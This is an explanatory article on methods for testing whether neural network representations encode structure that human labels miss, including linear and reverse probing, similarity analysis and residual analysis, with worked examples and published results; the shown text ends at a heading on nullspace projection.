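# Structure in learned representations beyond human labels, and how to test for it

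## Representations, labels, and what "beyond the labels" can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes in an image, a sentence or a sound, passes it through a series of layers, and produces an output such as the name of an object or the next word of a text. Each layer consists of units that compute a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and apply a fixed nonlinear function to that sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs meet some objective. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input, often called an "embedding".

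People choose a model's objective and training data but not what its internal representations encode. To find out what they encode, researchers usually compare them with labels, the descriptions that people have given to the same inputs. This works well for properties that people have labeled. It leaves open whether the representations also encode regularities that no label describes, and how to show that they do.

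### Reading a representation

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, write a representation as a function *f* that maps an image *x* to a vector *f(x)* of *D* real numbers. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Its last block of layers produces a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at every position, and averaging over the grid gives a single vector of 2,048 numbers. Reading a representation only requires running the image through the network, stopping at a chosen layer, and copying out the values. Toolboxes such as *THINGSvision* automate the copying.

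The vector contains no information about the image that the pixels did not already contain. If one layer computes *Y* from the image *X*, and a later layer computes *Z* from *Y*, then *I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)*, where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Layers can lose information about the image or change its form, but they cannot add any. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates why form matters with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time to escape only from the photograph.

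One useful form of structure is a direction. For each class, the last step of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the entries in the vector, which amounts to measuring how far the vector extends in one direction. Training therefore pushes the vectors for lion images far along the lion direction. This pressure acts on earlier layers only indirectly, yet directions often carry meaning there too. The "linear representation hypothesis" generalises this observation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a version in which a concept corresponds to a direction *φ*, the projection of a vector onto *φ* measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding *φ* to the vector shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. They find good support for the claim that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence against the claim that all do.

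The distance between vectors can also be meaningful. Many image networks train without labels on a contrastive objective, which means they learn to give nearby vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph and distant vectors to versions of different photographs. Photographs that end up close together after this training presumably have something in common, but we cannot tell what it is from the vectors alone.

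### Why a label set is always partial

A label set is all the human annotations available for a dataset, and "unlabelled" only means something relative to a stated label set. ImageNet, the standard benchmark of image classification, assigns each photograph one of 1,000 class names. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) argued that a single name can grossly under-represent what a photograph shows. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images from scratch. One photograph originally labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of them ImageNet classes. A third of the images contained several classes, about 12% had a wrong label, and 3.8% showed no ImageNet class at all. Which of several objects got the original label usually depended on the search query that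 had retrieved the image.

The new labels are much richer, with a box around each object and five attributes, such as whether the object is a toy or drawing, or appears only as a reflection. But they cover only the same 1,000 classes, and they don't record who is holding the phone or whether the desk is in an office or a bedroom. More effort would not have produced a complete list. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but dropped this because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then limited the labels to objects that stand out on first viewing.

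### The linear probe and its blind spot

Researchers usually compare a representation with a set of labels by training a linear probe, a method Alain and Bengio introduced. The probe is a small classifier that takes the vector *h* from one layer and predicts the label as softmax(*Wh + b*), where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only *W* and *b* and leaves the network unchanged. Probes can be placed at many layers to compare them. On ResNet-50, probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. A probe can predict any annotated property, not just the labels the network was trained on. The method also works on language models, and *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)* describes a probe that uses layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to predict whether a statement is true, with 94% accuracy on clear-cut statements.

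A probe's high score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A flexible enough probe can also memorise the labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting the difference between the two accuracies.

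No baseline removes the main limitation of probes, however, which is that they need labels to predict and so can only find what someone has annotated. Laina and colleagues make this point about probes, and Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, extends it to any method that matches units against a fixed list of concepts. Such a method returns the best match on the list even if the right concept is missing. Räz notes, for example, that when the list contains "airplane", the network may have picked out a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

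Using a longer list of labels helps only somewhat. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning (2025)* examined a model trained on what an infant saw and heard, and found neurons for visual concepts outside the vocabulary of the training data. It found them by matching each neuron against 30,427 words, so it could not have identified a concept missing from that list.

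### Five meanings of "beyond the labels"

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that may or may not have a natural human description, and observe that most research concentrates on concepts people readily understand. Structure "beyond the labels" can mean anything from a class missing from ImageNet to something no human could ever see. The phrase covers at least five different claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

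The most modest claim is that a representation divides a labelled class into subclasses. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) examined 3,000 groups into which a network called SeLa had sorted ImageNet photographs without using the labels. ImageNet has one volleyball class, but SeLa had separate groups for beach volleyball and indoor volleyball. Testing such a claim requires checking, within a single class, whether the division is consistent enough for people, or a second network, to reproduce on new images.

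A representation may instead encode combinations of labelled attributes. For example, a network may group red apples together without having a general direction for red, even if "red" and "apple" are both in the label set. The 2022 paper on reverse probing by Laina and colleagues gives a schematic example with four tight clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Suppose the squares are on the left with red above blue, and the circles are on the right with blue above red. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour does no better than chance, although every cluster has exactly one colour. Testing for combinations requires using all the labels jointly, for example by predicting the cluster from them, as a reverse probe does. This structure is beyond each individual label but not beyond the label set.

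Other properties were never annotated, though anyone could name them. One of the SeLa groups consists of photographs of babies. ImageNet has no class for babies, and the most frequent label in the group is "bassinet". Judged by the labels, this is a mediocre, mixed cluster, but a person looking at the pictures immediately sees what they have in common. The hard part is noticing such a property. Once someone has, they can easily test for it by annotating the photographs for babies and training an ordinary probe.

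People may recognise some groupings that they cannot put into words. *Capability ≠ Interpretability (2026)* reproduces a trial from an earlier experiment in which participants see pictures that strongly activate a unit and pictures that barely activate it, then decide which of two new pictures belongs with the strong ones. The weak pictures show that the unit is not a corn detector. The trial is easy, even though it is hard to describe the visual pattern that the strong pictures share. It may be too easy, because a participant can get it right by ruling out the corn, without having grasped the pattern. A test for this kind of structure therefore needs two scores, one from people who learn the grouping from examples and one from people who get only a written description, and it needs examples that do not give the answer away by elimination. The names researchers attach to groupings can also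 be strained. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition (2026)* lists 66 named dimensions behind human judgements of object similarity. Most of the names are plain, like "food-related" or "metallic or artificial", but one is "oriented or many things".

Finally, a representation may record regularities that people cannot perceive. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) saved ImageNet photographs at six levels of JPEG compression, with differences that are often invisible, and trained linear classifiers to recover the level from the vectors of 47 image networks. The classifiers' accuracy exceeded 80% for the best networks, which had trained on pairs of images and captions, compared with one in six for guessing. Human judges cannot test this kind of claim, so the experimenter has to vary the property while keeping the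 picture the same, or have a record of it from another source, such as the camera data stored with a photograph.

### Comparing similarities instead of labels

Probes depend on labels, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks (2025)* calls it an open question how to measure the meaning of representations when no labels exist. Comparing patterns of similarity is a partial solution. For example, given photographs of a baby in a bassinet, a baby on a quilt, and an empty bassinet, we can compute how different the two vectors are for each pair. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between them. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* applied this measure to both models and brain recordings. The table below gives invented values for a network and for a person's ratings, along with the values implied by the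 ImageNet labels alone (0 for the same label, 1 for different labels).

| Pair | ImageNet label | Network | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in bassinet, baby on quilt | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Baby in bassinet, empty bassinet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Baby on quilt, empty bassinet | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With more items, these values form a square dissimilarity table with a row and a column for each item. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* explains that the table is symmetric and that its diagonal is zero because no item differs from itself. Ninety-six pictures give 4,560 distinct pairs. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, correlates two such tables over the same items. In the example, the network correlates at 0.95 with the person and at 0.08 with the labels, but three pairs are far too few to support any conclusion.

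RSA can compare two systems that have nothing in common except the items. Comparing activity directly would require a rule for which unit in the network corresponds to which cell in a brain or unit in another network, and *Representational geometry* points out that such a mapping is difficult to establish and generally takes a separate set of data. RSA needs neither a mapping nor names. However, each table combines every property that affects similarity, so a high correlation shows that two systems agree without showing which properties they agree on. Shared sensitivity to babies would produce the result above, but shared sensitivity to skin tones might too.

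The odd-one-out task avoids asking people to rate dissimilarity on a numerical scale, which they find awkward. A participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. For a network, the experimenter finds the pair with the smallest dissimilarity and takes the remaining item as the choice. Here, given a baby in a bassinet, a baby on a quilt and an empty bassinet, both the network and the person pick the empty bassinet, while going by the labels would make the baby on the quilt the odd one out. Which property matters depends on the third item. The two babies still belong together if the empty bassinet is replaced by an empty quilt, but if it is replaced by a third baby, the choice has to depend on something else, perhaps the bedding. Choices over many triplets show which properties a person or a network relies on, without anyone having to list them beforehand.

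### What a positive claim has to show

Suppose that someone reports a new dimension, an ordering of the inputs that no label names. The claim needs several kinds of support.

Structure in a representation is beyond the labels only if no annotation in the stated label set, or combination of annotations, explains it. Combinations matter because an apparent discovery may be "red" and "apple" together. Researchers check this by predicting the representation from the labels, or by subtracting the predictable part and studying what remains, called the residual.

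The structure must not be an artefact. Pixels and network architecture produce a good deal of order before any learning, as the untrained digit network showed. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models (2026)* found that how well an untrained network could predict a dimension partly indicated whether human raters had called that dimension visual (0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). JPEG compression is a harder case because the regularity it creates is real and the networks do encode it, but it belongs to the file, not the scene. Whether to call it an artefact depends on what the claim was about.

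The structure must be reproducible on other samples of the data, after retraining from a different random start, and preferably in other networks. In the 2020 study, Laina and colleagues compared the SeLa groups with groups from MoCo, a network trained by a quite different method. On a measure where higher scores mean more overlap, the two sets of groups scored 44.0 against each other, while SeLa scored 40.7 and MoCo 37.3 against the ImageNet classes. This is encouraging, although part of the agreement may be due to both networks having learned from the same photographs.

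Showing what a structure does in a model takes more evidence than showing that it exists. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that part of a model represents a concept only if the part becomes active when the concept is present and removing or altering the part changes the predictions in the corresponding way. Probes and dissimilarity tables provide evidence only about the first condition. They do not show that the model uses the information they find, because a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

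Whether people can recognise the structure is a separate question from whether the network uses it. Ramos and colleagues found that compression traces invisible to the eye can change the class predicted for a photograph from its nearest neighbours in a network's representation. Conversely, people might sort pictures perfectly by a grouping that the network computes in a middle layer and never uses.

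## How much of a representation the labels explain

A linear probe predicts a label from a vector. Quantized reverse probing, which Laina and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in the opposite direction, from all the labels of an image to its vector, and so measures how much of the representation the label set covers as a whole. It is "quantized" because the reverse probe predicts only which of *K* clusters the vector belongs to, rather than all 2,048 numbers of a ResNet-50 vector. Predicting clusters keeps the size of the error from depending on the scale of the vectors, which differs between networks for reasons unrelated to meaning.

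### From labels to bits

The procedure starts by clustering the vectors with K-means, which uses no labels. The algorithm places *K* centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. Each image then has a cluster number *c* in place of its vector.

The next step is to give every image as many kinds of label as possible. ImageNet has only one class per photograph, so Laina and colleagues ran classifiers trained on other datasets over the same photographs. These added 691 labels for objects, 467 for types and properties of scenes, 114 for materials, 58 for textures and colours, and 13 for everything else, such as the presence of text, the mood of the picture and the photographic style. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes included, the labels for each image form a list *y* of 2,343 zeros and ones.

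A linear model then learns to predict *c* from *y*. For each cluster, it sums one weight per label the image has, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities *q(c|y)*. The model is trained on 80% of the images and tested on the remaining 20%.

The last step converts the test result into mutual information:

*I(c;y) = H(c) − H(c|y)*

*H(c)* is the entropy of the clusters, or the uncertainty about an image's cluster before its labels are known. It follows from the cluster sizes, and is about 10 bits for 1,000 equally large clusters. *H(c|y)* is the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known. It can't be calculated directly from counts, because most combinations of the 2,343 labels occur once or never. The substitute is the reverse probe's average cross-entropy on the test images, where the cross-entropy for each image is −log *q(c|y)* for the correct cluster. No predictor can achieve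 an average cross-entropy below the true *H(c|y)*, apart from sampling error, so subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from *H(c)* gives a lower bound on the information the labels provide about the clusters. A bad probe makes the labels look less informative than they are. The probe is tested on new images because one that had memorised its training images would make the labels look too informative if tested on them.

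### Red squares and blue circles in numbers

In the earlier example with four clusters of red and blue squares and circles, a forward probe for colour does no better than chance, as if the network did not represent colour. Reverse probing leads to the conclusion that it does.

Suppose the four clusters are equally large, so that *H(c)* is 2 bits. Knowing only an image's shape narrows the choice to two clusters and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing only its colour does the same, so colour carries as much information about the clusters as shape does. Knowing both leaves no uncertainty, so the labels explain all 2 bits.

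A linear model can express this even though it only adds up weights. Suppose it gives each cluster 10 points for a matching color and 10 for a matching shape. For a red square, the red-square cluster then scores 20, the two clusters that share one attribute with it score 10 each, and the blue-circle cluster scores 0. Softmax assigns more than 99.9% of the probability to the right cluster.

This works because every combination has its own cluster. If a network instead put red squares and blue circles into one cluster, and blue squares and red circles into another, color and shape together would still determine the cluster. But neither label alone would change the odds, and no weighted sum of the labels could separate the clusters. The linear reverse probe would do no better than chance, so structure that the labels fully explain would look as if it lay beyond them. A more flexible predictor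 could find the rule but would be more likely to overfit, which is why Laina and colleagues chose a linear one.

### The ImageNet results of 2022

Laina and colleagues applied the method to more than two dozen self-supervised networks, all trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, with *K* = 1,000. They reported a normalised score, where 0 means that the labels give no information about the clusters and 100 means that they determine them. With all the labels available, two contrastive networks with the ResNet-50 design, the early MoCo-v1 and its successor MoCo-v3, scored 55.9 and 71.5. A ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet classes themselves scored 83.2. Vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored higher: 79.1 for MoCo-v3, 81.5 for a self-supervised network called DINO, and 94.4 for a supervised network.

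The supervised networks' scores are weaker evidence than they look. The labels include the classes those networks learned to separate, and the number of clusters equals the number of classes, so K-means tends to split the data along class boundaries. A supervised network could have a lot of unlabelled structure within its classes and still score close to 100.

Self-supervised networks with higher accuracy on an ordinary linear probe usually had higher reverse scores too. But DINO's ResNet-50 version had higher linear probe accuracy than a network called OBoW (75.3% against 73.8%) and a lower reverse score (68.7 against 71.5). Evidently, a network can make classes easier to read out without grouping images in a way that labels describe better.

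The experiment that expands the label set is more useful for studying what lies beyond a given set of labels. Laina and colleagues trained a reverse probe on ImageNet classes alone, then added each of the other label groups separately. The table gives the normalised score for ImageNet classes alone and the change from each addition.

| Network | ImageNet classes | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures | Other |
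|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

MoCo-v1 groups photographs by scene and material in ways that ImageNet classes do not account for. Adding scene labels or material labels to those classes explains as much extra structure as adding labels for 691 more objects. MoCo-v3 has little of this structure. Although it was trained without labels, its clusters follow the ImageNet classes more closely, and the structure those classes leave unexplained is mostly not related to scene, material or texture.

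Extra labels cannot reduce true mutual information, since they can be ignored, so a drop of 0.4 must come from the estimation, probably from overfitting. The drop gives a rough scale for the error, and MoCo-v3's gains of 0.3 and 0.2 are no larger than that. Its gains from adding each group separately may also understate what the extra labels contribute, because its score with all groups at once was almost four points higher than with ImageNet classes alone.

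The added labels only partly repeat the ImageNet classes. A linear model given just the added labels picked the right class out of 1,000 for 46.8% of the photographs.

### Two clusters of French horns

The method can also identify what distinguishes particular clusters. Laina and colleagues looked for pairs of clusters that the reverse probe often confused when given only ImageNet classes, but much less often after they added a group of labels. The new probe's weights show which labels made the difference.

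MoCo-v2 has two clusters that both fit the ImageNet class "French horn", and the probe cannot distinguish them from the class alone. Adding object labels sharply reduces the confusion because the network had separated horns with people from horns without, and "person" and related labels such as "human hand" and "human face" capture that difference. Two clusters of hockey pucks could be told apart in the same way. Scene labels distinguished flying birds from perched ones and the inside of a building from the outside.

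However, the technique cannot find structure that the enlarged label set doesn't cover. It finds a pair of clusters only if an added label resolves the confusion between them. Pairs that stay confused with all 2,343 labels might contain unlabelled structure, but the method cannot examine them further.

### Why the score depends on the number of clusters

Clustering discards most of the representation before the score is computed, so a score of 71 does not mean that the labels explain 71% of the representation. With 1,000 clusters and about 1.28 million training photographs, the average cluster contains about 1,280 photographs, and variation within a cluster does not affect the score.

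Raising *K* brings some of this variation back, but it also tends to raise the mutual information, because splitting a cluster can never lower it. If every photograph is its own cluster, the mutual information reaches its maximum without any grouping at all. Normalisation does not fully correct for this. For the first version of the SeLa network, normalised mutual information rose from 59.9 with 1,000 K-means clusters to 64.7 with 3,000. But adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, fell from 49.0 to 37.4, and the probe's accuracy at naming the exact cluster fell from 41% to 33%. So the labels explain either more or less of the same network as the clusters get finer, depending on the measure.

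Comparisons between networks are more reliable than absolute values. The networks' ranking stayed mostly the same for *K* from 1,000 to 3,000, although BYOL gained on the others as *K* increased and PCL-v2 fell behind.

The choice of layer also affects how much the labels explain. *MIM-Refiner* (2024) compared K-means clusters at successive depths of large vision transformers. The clusters changed a good deal from one early block to the next, and they matched ImageNet classes more closely only in the later blocks. An "unexplained share" therefore applies only to one layer, one dataset and one value of *K*. The learned relation between labels and clusters also transfers poorly to other datasets. Laina and colleagues applied probes trained on ImageNet, without its class labels, to ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. For MoCo-v2, the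 share of correctly predicted clusters fell from 40% to 13%.

### Labels that come from classifiers

Other neural networks, not people, produced nearly all the added labels. Laina and colleagues argue that these classifiers' errors are small compared with how loosely the labels relate to the clusters. They concede that the mood classifier was somewhat unreliable. The material and texture classifiers also return only one label per picture, so a picture of a glass on a wooden table is labelled glass or wood, but not both.

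Missing and wrong labels make the explained share too small, but it can also come out too large. Suppose the "person" classifier tends to respond to stage lighting, and the network under study groups pictures by stage lighting. The faulty label will then predict the cluster well, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the network groups pictures by people. Classifiers and self-supervised networks learn from similar photographs and often share a design, so they may also share errors. Checking the decisive labels by hand, at least for the clusters used in the argument, would settle the matter for those clusters.

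### What the unexplained part consists of

Some of the remainder may be structure that no label describes, but arbitrary cuts also produce a remainder. K-means always returns *K* clusters, whether or not the vectors fall into *K* groups. Suppose the labels perfectly identify 500 classes, each forming one even cloud of vectors, and K-means with *K* = 1,000 cuts every cloud in half. The labels cannot predict which half an image lands in, so one of about ten bits remains unexplained, even though the split reflects no structure in the vectors. Laina and colleagues found that scores varied by only about 0.1 between repeated clusterings, but this doesn't show that the clusters were stable, because the cuts could fall in different places each time and leave the same amount unexplained.

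In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) tested how well clusters of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras matched species labels. They took 200 images of each of 30 mammal and 30 bird species, used t-SNE to compress each image's vector to two numbers, and clustered the results. They scored the clusters with the V-measure, a normalised mutual information between clusters and species that runs from 0 to 1. With DINOv3, a self-supervised successor of DINO, the score reached 0.943, although the clustering algorithm was not given the number of species. Averaged over all clustering set-ups, DINOv3 scored 0.82 and DINOv2 0.77, while three networks trained on images paired with text scored between 0.60 and 0.65. One of those three, BioCLIP 2, was trained specifically on images of organisms.

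Markoff and colleagues then deliberately split the images too finely, into 211 to 278 clusters for 30 species. One of them inspected every image in 643 of these clusters, from seven species. Almost every cluster contained a single species, so species labels could not explain the splits. In 293 clusters (46%), all or nearly all the images shared a visible trait. The trait was biological in 165 of these, such as age, sex or coat colour. In the other 128, it was the type of image, the setting or the viewpoint, such as infrared night pictures or snow. The inspector noticed no shared trait in the remaining 350 clusters.

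Some of the traits are convincing. Wolves with dark fur formed their own cluster in all ten random samples of images, and they came from 24 different camera locations, so the background of a single camera can't explain the cluster. Young jackals formed a cluster in only five samples. The 46% is probably high for animals in general, because the researchers had already noticed traits in the seven species they used. However, only one person inspected the clusters and may have missed some traits. t-SNE also distorts distances and can create divisions that the original vectors lack. Even in these favourable species, the inspector found no recognisable trait in more than half of the clusters that the labels failed to explain.

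### Language and speech

In language models, much of what single labels miss is mixtures of labels. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) sorted words in context into 1,000 clusters at every layer of seven models. They counted a cluster as explained if at least 90% of its words shared one label from a long list covering spelling, grammar and meaning. The share of explained clusters ranged from 44% in XLNet to 72% in XLM-R, a multilingual model. A high share can come from shallow properties. XLM-R's is due in good part to clusters of words with a sequence of letters in common, a by-product of how the model splits words into pieces.

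Among the unexplained clusters, Sajjad and colleagues found one of place names and their corresponding adjectives, and one of verbs in several tenses with related meanings. Merging fine grammatical and semantic tags into coarser ones, so that all verb forms count as "verb", raised the explained share to 55% for XLNet and 81% for XLM-R. Part of this gain is automatic, because broader categories are easier to match. Very small clusters are also easy to match. In an example from Sajjad and colleagues, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a perfect match for "adjective", although that label doesn't explain why these two words were grouped. Similarly, "verb" fits the verb cluster, but none of the available labels captures the meaning its members share, which is the better candidate for structure beyond the label set.

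Human labels explain no more of the representations in newer, far larger language models. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) clustered the vectors of 1,049 words from classic psychology experiments, which belong to 34 categories such as furniture and birds. Across more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, adjusted mutual information between clusters and categories averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Because Shani and colleagues used a single set of categories, these figures correspond to the ImageNet-only column in the table above, and other labels might well explain part of the rest.

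*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does this without clustering. It uses linear regression to predict the numbers in the vector from the labels, and reports the fraction of their variance that the labels leave unexplained. Dividing by the total variance solves the problem of scale that led Laina and colleagues to use clusters. *Beyond Decodability* measures what one group of labels contributes by removing it and checking how much the unexplained fraction grows.

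The regression can give very different results from an ordinary forward probe. In the speech model wav2vec2, a forward probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing the speech sounds from the regression worsened its fit more than removing the speaker did. After the model was trained further to recognise speakers, the vectors in its top layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information, although a forward probe could still partly recover the speech sounds.

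Shen and colleagues also tested whether a group of labels looks important simply because it is large. They described word meaning with 100 numbers. Reducing these to 25 left 57% of the group's contribution, and reducing them to 10 left 29%. Group size may also affect the ImageNet results, where object labels outnumber texture and colour labels by twelve to one. But size cannot fully explain those results, since 114 material labels added as much to MoCo-v1's score as 467 scene labels did.

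## Removing the labelled attributes and examining the residual

The regression that Shen and colleagues ran on speech models leaves a residual for every input. This residual is the obvious place to look for structure that no label describes, because the labelled attributes no longer obscure it. But the residual also contains combinations of labelled attributes, traces of wrong labels, and noise. Subtracting the labelled attributes can also remove part of the property one is looking for.

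### The procedure

Write the vectors of *n* inputs as the rows of a matrix *Z*, with one column for each number in a vector. Write the labels of the same inputs as the rows of a matrix *Y*, with one column per label, and subtract the mean from every column of both. Linear regression then finds the matrix *B* that brings *YB* as close as possible to *Z* in squared error. Each row of *B* holds what one label adds to the vector, so *YB* is the representation rebuilt from the labels alone. The residual is

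*R = Z − YB*

and the explained share is 1 − ‖*R*‖²/‖*Z*‖², where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of all squared entries.

*B* should be fitted on different inputs from those used to compute *R*, because regression also fits noise. When *B* is fitted on *n* inputs, *m* random labels explain about *m/n* of the variance on those same inputs. For example, 2,343 random labels, the number in the reverse-probing study, would appear to explain about 47% of the variance in the representation of 5,000 photographs. The usual remedy is to divide the inputs into parts, fit *B* on all parts but one, compute *R* for the part left out, and repeat for each part. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) leaves out one item at a time, predicts its vector from its attributes with a *B* fitted on all the others, and compares the errors with those from a random pairing of items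 and attributes.

The next step is to search the residual *R* for structure. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the rows of *R* vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. K-means can be used instead to look for clusters. Both methods always return something, even from pure noise.

### A worked example

Suppose eight items show every combination of three properties. The variable *a* is +1 for red and −1 for blue, *b* is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and *c* is +1 for glossy and −1 for matte. Colour and shape have labels, but glossiness does not. The network represents each item by the three numbers (2*a*, *b*+*c*, *ab*+*c*). The product *ab* is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two combinations, which is the same pattern that the linear reverse probe could not capture. The eight items are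 the whole population, so we can compute *B* directly from them.

| Item | Representation | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, glossy | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Red square, matte | (2, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Red circle, glossy | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Red circle, matte | (2, −2, −2) | (0, −1, −2) |
| Blue square, glossy | (−2, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Blue square, matte | (−2, 0, −2) | (0, −1, −2) |
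| Blue circle, glossy | (−2, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Blue circle, matte | (−2, −2, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |

The three numbers have variances of 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Colour predicts the first number completely, and shape predicts the *b* in the second. Neither label predicts anything in the third, because *ab* averages zero among red items, among blue items, among squares and among circles. The labels therefore explain 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 of the 8 units of variance, and the residual is (0, *c*, *ab*+*c*).

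The last two columns of the residual have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. The leading component of such a matrix gives the second column a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 1.618, so each item's score is

*c* + 1.618(*ab* + *c*) = 2.618*c* + 1.618*ab*

This component mixes a new property, glossiness, with an interaction between two labelled ones, colour and shape. It holds 87% of the residual variance, so an analyst might well report it as a hidden dimension. That would be partly right, since its correlation with glossiness is 0.85. But the items at its top are glossy red squares and glossy blue circles, and those at its bottom are matte red circles and matte blue squares, so someone comparing the two ends would have trouble saying what the dimension is.

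Adding *ab* to the regression as a third label fixes the problem. The explained share rises to 6/8, the residual becomes (0, *c*, *c*), and its only component is glossiness.

The explained share also depends on how the network scales its numbers. If the first number were 20*a* instead of 2*a*, colour and shape would explain 99% of the variance, even though glossiness would be just as present as before. Whitening removes this dependence by transforming the vectors so that every direction has the same variance. The share in the example is then 5/9, whatever the scale of the first number.

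Synthetic images give an idea of how much of a real residual consists of interactions between labelled attributes. dSprites is a set of simple computer-generated drawings that vary in shape, size, colour, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Nothing else varies, so there is no hidden property to find. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) restricted each image's vector to the directions that linear probes for the attributes use, and whitened the vectors. They then modelled each vector as a sum of one contribution per attribute value, which amounts to a regression on the labels without interactions. On dSprites and two other datasets, these sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance in networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. On dSprites,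 the remaining variance, roughly half, can only come from combinations of labelled attributes. An analyst who did not know how the drawings were made could mistake it for undiscovered structure.

An analyst can rarely add every interaction. The 2,343 labels in the reverse-probing study form 2.7 million pairs, more than twice the number of ImageNet training photographs, even before counting triples. The analyst has to choose which interactions to include, and the quality of the result depends on that choice.

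### Correlated attributes

Interactions make the residual look richer than it is. Correlations between labelled and unlabelled properties have the opposite effect.

In the example, glossiness was independent of color and shape. Suppose instead that 80% of the squares are glossy and 80% of the circles are matte, which gives *b* and *c* a correlation of 0.6. The best prediction of glossiness from shape is now 0.6*b*. Regression subtracts this prediction, which removes 0.6² = 36% of the variance of *c*. The network still computes the same three numbers from the same three properties, but the share that the labels seem to explain rises from 63% to 75%.

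The glossiness left in the residual is also distorted. It equals *c* − 0.6*b*, which is ±0.4 for items that follow the trend and ±1.6 for items that break it. A matte square therefore lies four times as far from zero as a glossy one, and the items that break the trend dominate any component found afterwards.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined 28 scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. They obtained a direction for each scale by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "awful". They then measured how far 301 words extend along each direction in the input word vectors of Gemma 3, a family of language models. The results correlated between 0.3 and 0.7 with survey participants' ratings of the same words.

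Many pairs of the 28 directions have a cosine between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means a right angle, even though a space with thousands of dimensions has room for all 28 to be at right angles. The pairs that lie close together are largely the ones that are also related in people's ratings (a correlation of 0.76). Three principal components account for 40% to 55% of the variance across all 28 scales, compared with 11% for three unrelated scales.

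Suppose only a few of these scales had labels. Regressing out one scale would remove little of the variance in most of the others, but regressing out a handful that together spanned the three shared components would remove around half the variance of the average unlabelled scale. Someone who then searched the residual for a soft–hard dimension would find a weak one and might conclude that the model barely represents it.

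Forcing the directions apart by whitening the vectors does not solve the problem of overlap. When Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which suggests that the overlap is part of what the scales mean. The overlap also affects the model's ratings. When they moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model rated winter as kinder too, and across pairs of scales such side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. Regression cannot show whether the shared part belongs to the labelled scale or the unlabelled one. It assigns all of it to the labelled scale, while variance partitioning reports it separately.

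### Nullspace projection and LEACE

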